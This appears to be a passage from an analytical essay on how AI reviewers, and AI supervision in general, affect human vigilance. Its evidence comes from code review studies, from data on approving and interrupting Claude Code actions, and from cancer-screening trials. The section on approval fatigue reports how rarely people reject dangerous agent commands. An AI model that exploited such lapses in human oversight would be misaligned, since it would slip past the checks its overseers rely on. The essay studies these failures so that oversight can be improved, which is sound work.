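How much of the AI's benefit this costs depends on *r*, the factor by which the person's miss rate grows. The person's extra misses affect only the share 1 − *a* of defects that the AI reviewer leaves behind. The expected gain was a share *a* of the defects the person used to miss. Dividing the loss by the gain gives

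offset = (*r* − 1)(1 − *a*) / *a*

| Share of defects the AI reviewer blocks | Defective changes the person sees | Person's predicted miss rate | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 in 100 | 16% | – |
| 50% | 5 in 95 | 20% | 23% |
| 80% | 2 in 92 | 25% | 14% |
| 90% | 1 in 91 | 29% | 9% |

A better AI reviewer makes the person worse at finding the remaining defects, but so few remain that the person's extra misses offset less of the AI reviewer's gain. In this example, the rarity of defects alone never comes close to cancelling that gain. With an AI reviewer that blocks 80% of defects, the person's miss rate would have to rise fivefold, to about 82%, to cancel it.

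These figures for code are inferred from results in visual search. People in the experiments usually looked for one kind of target and spent seconds on each image. A code reviewer spends minutes on a change and may object to many things, including poor names and missing tests, which stay common after serious bugs become rare. Commenting on most changes might keep a reviewer engaged, but it might also use up attention needed to find the rare serious bugs.

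The effect could also be larger than in the table. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% or fewer of searches.

How often the human reviewer sees defects also depends on how the team uses its AI reviewer. If the author fixes the bugs it finds before anyone else reads the change, the human rarely sees a defect. If its comments stay beside the unfixed code, the human still sees the defects, but they are already marked. Hiding the comments, which protected second inspectors from loafing in Cymek's experiments, wouldn't prevent the low-prevalence effect if authors had already made the fixes.

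The effect has been hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried making people respond more slowly and having two people search together, but neither helped them find more rare targets. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback did help, but they also increased false alarms. Some researchers plant extra targets to counter the effect, though in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* this did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

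### Reviewing AI-written code for months

Trust in a tool may grow over months, but laboratory sessions last only an hour or two. The best long-run data come from people who supervise AI assistants. They are the main check on the AI's work, whereas a reviewer working beside an AI reviewer shares the checking. Both still have to decide how far to trust a system they see every day.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. The data cover 11,429 reviews from public GitHub projects over 207 days in 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 43%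 in the last.

They did not word their comments less carefully. The researchers measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often they asked for something. None of these measures declined significantly, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because a reviewer who approves a change without commenting leaves no text to measure. Reviewers could skim more changes and still write careful comments on the ones they read properly.

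Yu and colleagues did find one change in the comments. They used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict, but different people changed in different directions. Moving to another part of a project would also change what a reviewer writes about, so this is weak evidence that reviewers became less careful. A classifier that used these numbers to spot later comments scored 0.74 on a common accuracy measure, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "later".

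Yu and colleagues acknowledge that approvals may have risen because the agents' code improved. Approval of pull requests written by people showed no clear trend over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but this doesn't show whether they trusted the agents more or the agents' work got better. When the researchers included calendar date in the analysis, a reviewer's experience still predicted approval and the date hardly mattered, which counts somewhat against a general improvement in the agents. But experience and date rise together for every reviewer, and seven months is a short time to separate their effects.

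Developers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. The code in their own projects would then improve even if the agents stayed the same. The number of defects found after the merge could help settle the matter, but the dataset doesn't include it.

### Passing checks and silent defects

An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling how good the code is. In the main study in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made an automated check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

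In the first round of three tasks, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%). They then saw how their solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51%). Detection in this study improved as participants gained experience with the agent, probably because they had learned that their earlier work contained errors. Most teams don't give their reviewers this kind of feedback.

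Participants were usually confident when they were wrong. They missed a silent defect and rated their confidence in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79%) the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. This looks more like complacency than a deliberate decision to save effort, although one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more checking.

In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants still did more than run the required check. But in 23 tasks they took only a generic step, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 5 of those they didn't realise what it meant. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. To expose this with a test, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

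Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at what happened after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits the idea that a failure makes people alert and a single success relaxes them again.

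The pattern is fragile, however. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed 39%, so if alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not 9%. The paper's total for silent defects fixed after a visible failure is also one higher than the sum for these two groups, and one more success would double the rate in the smaller group.

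### Approving and interrupting

The largest set of figures on how supervision changes with experience comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time of these studies, users had to approve each action by default but could let the agent run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

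Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but more interruptions don't show that people catch as many errors as before. Users who stop approving each step can no longer refuse a bad one, so they have to interrupt instead. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

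People can also intervene less while results improve. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Users who do approve each step may not be reading closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of inattention "approval fatigue". The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users had stopped paying attention, since most of the actions were probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented, so they were still willing to object to some of its proposals.

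In a controlled test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published the test to support replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also risked little, because they were not working on their own code. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Growing trust and rare targets would each produce such a decline, and the test can't separate the two, because every harmless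 request a tester approved was both another success for the agent and another search that found nothing.

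## How AI comments steer a code reviewer's attention

Growing trust and rare errors can both make a person look less carefully. A code reviewer who works as hard as ever can also start missing errors, because an AI reviewer's comments draw attention to particular lines. Unless the whole review takes longer, 20 minutes spent checking those comments leaves 20 fewer minutes for the rest of the code. Most of the errors the AI missed are in that remaining code, so the reviewer can find fewer of them even if total effort stays the same or rises.

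Reviewers' attention seems easy to redirect. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to find a bug if its file was listed first. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, cites another in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when the change was labelled as machine-written.

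### Starting from a GPT-4 review

Tufano and colleagues also ran an experiment on AI comments. They planted 48 issues in 12 Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. About 70% of the issues, such as duplicated code or outdated documentation, made the code harder to maintain. The rest were functional bugs.

The experiment had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, developers had no AI review. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could edit it, delete parts or add to it. In the third, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted issue, had GPT-4 reword it, and told the developers that a machine had generated it.

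| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average supplied points kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average points in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Mean minutes per review | 42 | 56 | 57 |

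On average, reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's points. (The figures in the table give 81%, probably because the 89% averages the share kept in each review.) They added about 4.7 points of their own, compared with the 7.7 that people reported when they started from nothing. Some of the drop is harmless, since reviewers don't need to repeat points GPT-4 has already made.

A typical review covered about as many lines with the GPT-4 review as without it, but different reviewers tended to comment on the same lines. Part of this overlap is automatic, because people who reviewed the same program received the same AI comments and kept most of them. The experiment recorded only where people commented, so they may have read the other lines and found nothing to say. Still, a team that assigns two reviewers to a change hopes they will notice different things, and giving both the same AI comments makes that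 less likely.

Reviewers took longer on average when they had the GPT-4 review, though the differences were not statistically significant. They had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. They were no more confident in the result.

Many of GPT-4's extra points were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's extra points 1.6. One was a suggestion to add comments to code that was already clear. But GPT-4 missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

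### Where the gain went

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and people working alone found a median of 50%. If people had searched as well as before and the AI's misses were no harder than other issues, the earlier formula predicts that together they would find

0.42 + (0.58 × 0.50) = 0.71

or 71%. They found 50%, so the offset is the whole expected gain. If reviewers kept every planted issue that GPT-4 had found, their residual detection was only

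(0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58 = 0.14

or 14%. As a rough illustration, suppose reviewers find errors as in the random search described earlier. Someone who finds half of them in 42 minutes would find 14% in about nine minutes. These reviewers spent 56 minutes on average, so by this measure most of their time did little to find what GPT-4 had missed.

The 14% figure is uncertain. It combines a mean (the 42%) with a median (the 50%), and the two measures could differ a good deal with so few reviews. Reviewers may also have deleted some of GPT-4's valid findings. If they kept only 89% of the planted issues GPT-4 found, they detected about 22% of the ones it missed.

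The complete offset has somewhat better support. Tufano and colleagues also fitted a regression that counts each planted issue separately and adjusts for program, issue type and developer experience. The odds of finding an issue were almost exactly the same with the GPT-4 review as without it, with a 95% range from about half to about double. Going from 50% to 71% would require odds about 2.4 times as high, which is outside that range. At the top of the range, the pair would find about 66% of the issues and the offset would be about a quarter. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the regression treats several issues judged by one person as independent evidence.

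The issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people. The paper doesn't report how often people working alone found those issues. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the equivalent figure was about 36%. If that rate applied here, the expected total would be 63% instead of 71%.

The difficulty of the issues GPT-4 missed is unlikely to explain the whole result, however. If reviewers had kept all of GPT-4's valid points and searched as well as before, the total could have stayed at 50% only if people working alone already found every planted issue that GPT-4 found. That much overlap is implausible, so reviewers either searched the rest of the code less effectively or discarded many valid findings. They kept a high share of GPT-4's points, which makes the second explanation less likely.

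### Newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers gave it only the program and a one-sentence prompt. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best AI detection rate rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months of 2026. Yang and colleagues still cited the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as controlled evidence that AI reviews redirect attention.

Steering would do less harm with a better AI reviewer. If visible comments had cut people's residual detection to 14% in that benchmark, the best AI reviewer and the human reviewers would together have caught about 76% of the bugs instead of 82%, an offset of about a fifth. But people may also follow a better AI reviewer more closely, so residual detection might not stay at 14%.

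The bugs that remain would also be in places that are hard to check. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large, varied changes and on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code. Comments on individual lines could distract a person from the wider reading needed to find such bugs.

### One comment from a colleague

Human comments don't seem to have such a strong effect. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review one of two small Java changes. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one of another. Some developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one bug of the repeated type, while the others saw no comments. The researchers recorded which developers found the other two bugs.

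| | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change: second bug of the type in the comment | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First change: bug of the other type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second change: second bug of the type in the comment | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second change: bug of the other type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

In the first change, the comment warned that a value passed into a method could be missing, which would crash the program. Reviewers rarely check for this because they assume the calling code has done so. With the comment as a reminder, far more reviewers found the second bug of this kind. In the second change, the comment was about a mishandled special case. Reviewers tend to look for these anyway, and the comment made no significant difference.

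Spadini and colleagues found no significant drop in detection of the other type of bug, and concluded that comments are helpful reminders that don't stop people from noticing other problems. But in both code changes, people who saw a comment found the other type of bug less often, which is the direction steering would produce. Across the two changes, 63% of them found it, compared with 71% of those who saw no comment. The researchers argue that a larger study would find at most a trivial effect, but with so few people, the true effect could be anything from a fall of nearly 30 percentage points to a rise of about 11.

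Both experiments' results can be true. Spadini and colleagues showed people a single comment and asked them to continue the review, so there was clearly more to do. GPT-4 supplied nearly nine points on average, which looks more like a finished review, and its comments took longer to check. An AI reviewer that leaves one or two comments about a neglected kind of bug might therefore help people find more bugs of that kind, while one that comments throughout the change might leave them little time to search.

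### Feeling responsible for the AI's work

Meta measured how much time AI output can add to a review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and drafts a patch, a code change to resolve it. In late 2024, Meta ran two randomised trials, each comparing GPT-4o patches with no AI patches. In the first, reviewers could see the patches. In the second, the tool showed them to the change's author but collapsed them for reviewers, who could still open them.

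| Difference from having no AI patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time the change spent in review | +5.5% | +0.42% |
| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | +6.7% | +1.24% |
| Time from publication to closing | +3.0% | +0.26% |

Only the first two increases in the first trial were statistically significant. Reviewers said they felt they had to check the patches before accepting a change, although fixing the code was the author's job. Collapsing the patches removed most of the delay, and authors still applied them about as often.

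Adding an AI's work to a review can therefore make people spend more time on it. But these trials didn't measure how well reviewers detected defects, so they don't show whether reviewers kept reading the original code as carefully. If checking the patches took more than the extra 6.7% of review time, reviewers must have spent less time on other parts of the review. The patches also responded to comments the reviewers had written, so they were less likely than an AI reviewer's comments to draw attention to new parts of the code.

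Developers say they check AI comments too. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% said they did, and only 4% said they mostly ignored the comments. The 89% may not check every comment, since they were reporting which ways of responding to AI comments they had used.

Checking the AI's comments protects against errors of commission but not against errors of omission, where the AI has left no comment to check. A reviewer could carefully verify every AI comment and still find only 14% of what the AI missed.

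Many developers seem aware of this risk. In the same survey, 57% said they had used AI comments to understand a change or guide their attention, and 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Developers offered helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but not for this one.

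### Steering on purpose

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlight, a tool at Meta that directs reviewers' attention by marking the few parts of a large change that most need a person to read them. A language model proposes parts to mark, then discards the weak candidates in a second pass. The tool ranks the rest by severity and explains why each one matters.

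Steering reviewers' attention could improve on what they do now, since nobody reads every line of a huge change with equal care. If a tool marks the code where human judgement adds most, reviewers could find more of the bugs the AI missed. A list of bugs the AI has already found is less useful for this purpose, because it sends reviewers to the places where they are least needed.

Meta's researchers tested Spotlight on about 300 past code changes by comparing its output with comments that human reviewers had left. Spotlight was 2.4 times as good as the company's existing AI reviewer at judging whether a change needed a comment. But the test didn't measure how people using Spotlight treat the code it leaves unmarked. It also excluded problems that a reviewer couldn't have recognised from the changed code alone, so it shows little about how well Spotlight finds bugs that depend on wider context.

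Newman and colleagues recommend tools that prioritise reviewers' attention, but warn that such tools may make reviewers worse at finding defects on their own. They suggest that a tool could reduce this bias by showing how uncertain it is.

### Holding the comments back

Tufano and colleagues advise teams to show AI comments only after the person has finished reviewing, but they didn't test this order. If reviewers read as carefully as they did without an AI review and then accepted all of the AI's valid comments, the figures above suggest that they and the AI together would find between 63% and 71% of the planted issues, up from 50%. Cymek's blinded pairs, who also couldn't see each other's results, kept the full benefit of a second inspection.

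Having reviewers read the code before they see the AI review duplicates work, and Tufano and colleagues accept that it won't save time. But showing the AI review first didn't save time in their experiment either, so a team may lose less time than it expects by having the human go first.

Spadini and colleagues considered hiding human comments in the same way and saw no evidence to justify it. They argue that it would make review less transparent, reduce what colleagues learn from each other and cause duplicate work. Most of these objections apply less to AI comments that appear an hour later. Delayed comments might also keep the reminder effect, if reviewers go back to look for more bugs of the kind the AI has just pointed out. Comparing their own list with the AI's would also show reviewers some of what they had missed. Such feedback may have helped the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues'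 study.

A more practical objection is that many developers want the AI's view first. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar try two versions of an AI assistant. One gave a summary and possible concerns at the start, while the other only answered questions. The researchers designed the second partly to avoid the steering that Tufano and colleagues had found, but developers generally preferred the first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study recorded the developers' preferences, not how many bugs they found. Developers may be least able to notice what a summary leaves out when the code is unfamiliar.

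Hiding the official AI review's comments also doesn't stop reviewers from consulting another AI tool. Of all the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues, 82% had personally used AI to review code. A team that wants an independent human reading would need reviewers to agree not to consult other AI tools first.

Newman and colleagues recommend instead that code authors be required to run an AI review and deal with its findings before anyone else reads the change. Developers in the survey rated this kind of check before human review as the most helpful strategy. The human reviewer then sees corrected code with few or no AI comments to steer their attention. Reviewers could still become less careful, though, because they know an AI has checked the code and may trust it, and because they find fewer errors themselves.

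A team could combine the two orders by having the author fix what one AI review finds, then withholding the results of a second AI review until the human reviewer has submitted comments. The second review would mostly report what the first one missed, which would reduce duplicated work. It would be more useful if the two AI reviews differed, since running the same model twice may produce much the same list.

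## What happened to detection when AI joined cancer screening

Breast cancer screening lacks several of the problems that make code review hard to study. Every reader looks for the same thing, and a busy radiologist reads thousands of mammograms (breast X-rays) a year. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer.

Missed cancers often come to light too, because the woman is diagnosed before her next screening and a cancer registry records it. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between screenings an interval cancer. Readers did not miss all of these, since some tumours grow quickly after a clear scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites reviews that found highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram in about 20–30% of interval cancers.

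Researchers can count the cancers that people and software catch together. If they also give the same scans to readers who can't see the software's output, they can measure residual detection properly.

### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms, which marked suspicious regions. Radiologists were supposed to read the scan unaided, then turn on the marks and look again at those places. According to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, by 2008 radiologists used such software on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, at a cost of over $400 million a year.

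Early laboratory results were promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, from 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 women who later had interval cancers. They identified the cancer in 42% of readings with CAD marks and 32% without. But they also would have recalled 24% of the healthy women for further tests with the marks, compared with 17% without, so part of the gain may have come from being more willing to recall women in general.

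The gain mostly disappeared in ordinary practice. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes two studies by Fenton and colleagues. In the first, which covered American clinics between 1998 and 2002, radiologists became less accurate overall after their clinics adopted the software. The second, published in 2011, found more recalls but no rise in the share of cancers detected, and the detected cancers were no smaller or less advanced.

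Lehman and colleagues reached a similar result in 2015 with newer, digital mammograms. Radiologists found about four cancers per 1,000 women with or without the software. The researchers also compared each of 107 radiologists' readings with and without the software. The radiologists' odds of detecting a cancer that was present were about half as high with it, though the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from about 0.3 to almost 1. If the software caused that drop, it more than cancelled the expected gain. The study did not assign mammograms at random, so the two sets of patients may have differed.

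False alarms are one likely reason for the disappointment. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports one or two false marks per case. With about four cancers per 1,000 women, that means at least 250 false marks for every cancer. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false marks may well dismiss a correct one too. So the software could fail to help even if radiologists read the unmarked areas as carefully as before.

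British experience was better. A large trial there found that one reader with the software did about as well as two readers without it.

### Cancers the software did not mark

In a 2004 study, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues examined what happens when the software misses a cancer. They chose 60 cases, half of them cancers, so that the software was wrong about an unusually large share of the cancers. Twenty British film readers judged the cases with the software's marks available, and another 19 readers then judged them without the marks.

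The readers who saw the software's marks found fewer cancers than those who didn't, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Both groups saw the same cancers, so the gap can't be due to those cancers being harder to find. The code-review experiments lacked this comparison. The groups did contain different people, and the software failed much more often than it would in a clinic. The overall fall in detection is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the fall on unmarked cancers is still informative.

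In 2013 Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which 50 readers had judged 180 mammograms both with and without the software. On average, the software had made no significant difference. But with it, the 44 less accurate readers' detection rate for the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six most accurate readers' rate for the difficult ones fell by 14.5 points.

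A plausible explanation is that only the best readers could find the difficult cancers unaided, so only their detection could fall much. The software rarely marked those cancers, and a good reader may have dismissed a correct suspicion because there was no mark. The analysis was exploratory, and six readers is a very small sample. Still, it suggests what to look for in a software team. An AI reviewer could help most people with routine bugs while the strongest reviewers start missing subtle ones, and the team's average would barely change.

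### Radiologists given wrong ratings

Newer experiments have tested what happens when the software is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, covers the best known of them, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Dratsch's team asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings that the team had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

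| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI was wrong. These figures don't show how much harm the wrong ratings did, because they compare good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice. Some of the 80% may be due to help from the AI. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since it can be too high.

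Experience protected radiologists in Dratsch's study, whereas in Povyakalo's analysis detection fell most among the best readers. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Radiologists in Dratsch's study had to contradict an explicit rating, which takes confidence that beginners lack. The difficult cancers in Povyakalo's analysis mostly had no helpful mark, and weaker readers would have missed many of them anyway.

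People don't always defer to an AI, though. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied radiologists who gave a second opinion on a scan after either an AI or a colleague had read it. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had given that opinion. The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, so many of its errors were probably ones a sceptical second reader could catch. The false alarms also lowered final accuracy, which was 81% with the AI and 85% with a colleague.

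In another reader study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time for two people to read a scan from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell by 7%, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose by 28%. Readers may have looked less carefully or demanded stronger evidence before flagging a scan, but less careful reading alone would not explain such a large rise in specificity.

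### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, had a much better outcome. It ran within Sweden's national programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and the second can see the first's assessment. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, the software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Among the first 80,000 women, 92% of the scans in the AI group had only one reader. The readers always saw the risk score. On scans scored 8 or higher, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologist had to read the scan without the marks first.

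*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these cancers.

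| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the programme found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. It narrowly met the trial's target of ruling out a rise of more than 20%.

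Humans and AI together clearly detected more cancers, but the benefit to patients is less certain. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and screening is meant to find those early, but others might never have harmed anyone. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade.

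### Why fewer readings found more cancers

The AI shifted radiologists' effort to the scans where they were most likely to find cancer. Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 80,000 women by risk score. Scans with a score of 10 made up about 7% of the AI group but contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, a rate of one cancer for every 14 scans. Among scans scored 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,000 scans.

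A second reading of those low-risk scans would have added little. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 18 in a group of 40,000. Single-read scans contained 15% of the cancers found. If the extra cancers found by second readers are distributed in the same proportion, reading those scans only once missed about three cancers. At that stage, screening had found 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group.

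Radiologists could also have read the low-risk scans (scores from 1 to 7) less carefully without changing the overall result much. Their single readings of these scans found six cancers. If they had missed another six through inattention, the AI group would still have been well ahead in cancers detected.

The trial's designers expected the scores to change how radiologists read scans. They hoped a low score would make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms and a high score would make them less inclined to dismiss a cancer. This makes use of the low-prevalence effect, since a radiologist who relaxes on the safest scans and concentrates on the riskiest ones can find more cancers with the same total effort.

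The trial doesn't show that human scrutiny held up. The 44% drop in readings came from the rules about who read what, and nobody measured how often radiologists found cancer on scans the AI had scored too low. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read, so the same people worked in both groups. Any general loss of skill would have affected both groups and left the difference between them unchanged. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once trials have shown it to be safe.

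Other large studies found similar results for joint detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI and one radiologist found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Because the AI alone found almost as many as the two radiologists, the good joint result can't rule out that the radiologist working with it relaxed, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

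In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women and found a detection rate 17.6% higher with AI support. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The system also warned radiologists when they were about to clear a scan it had rated highly suspicious, a safety net similar to an AI reviewer that runs after the human one.

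### Colonoscopy after AI became routine

People who work with AI every day might also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of these doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

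At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

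The study had no comparison group of centres that never got the AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed.

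Colonoscopies done with the AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had any AI, even though randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or a change in workload or patients lowered detection both with and without the AI.

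### Lost skill and relaxed attention

Doctors who relax when AI is on should recover as soon as it is switched off, whereas doctors who have lost skill should still miss more growths months later, even when trying hard. The doctors in the Polish study worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, so they might have lost skill, or they might have carried over a habit from the assisted days, such as waiting for the software to highlight something. Such a habit is plausible because an eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the AI is on.

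Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether using AI causes a lasting loss of detection skill. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

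| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower, with a 95% range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The equivalent fall in Poland was 31%, which is outside that range, although the Polish estimate is uncertain and is based on a different measure.

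Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a habit better than a loss of skill. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to forget how to recognise a growth.

The Norwegian study can't rule out a modest loss of skill, however. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two years it lasted, and their ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software while it was on, so they may have mostly ignored it, which would make them unlikely to lose skill because of it.

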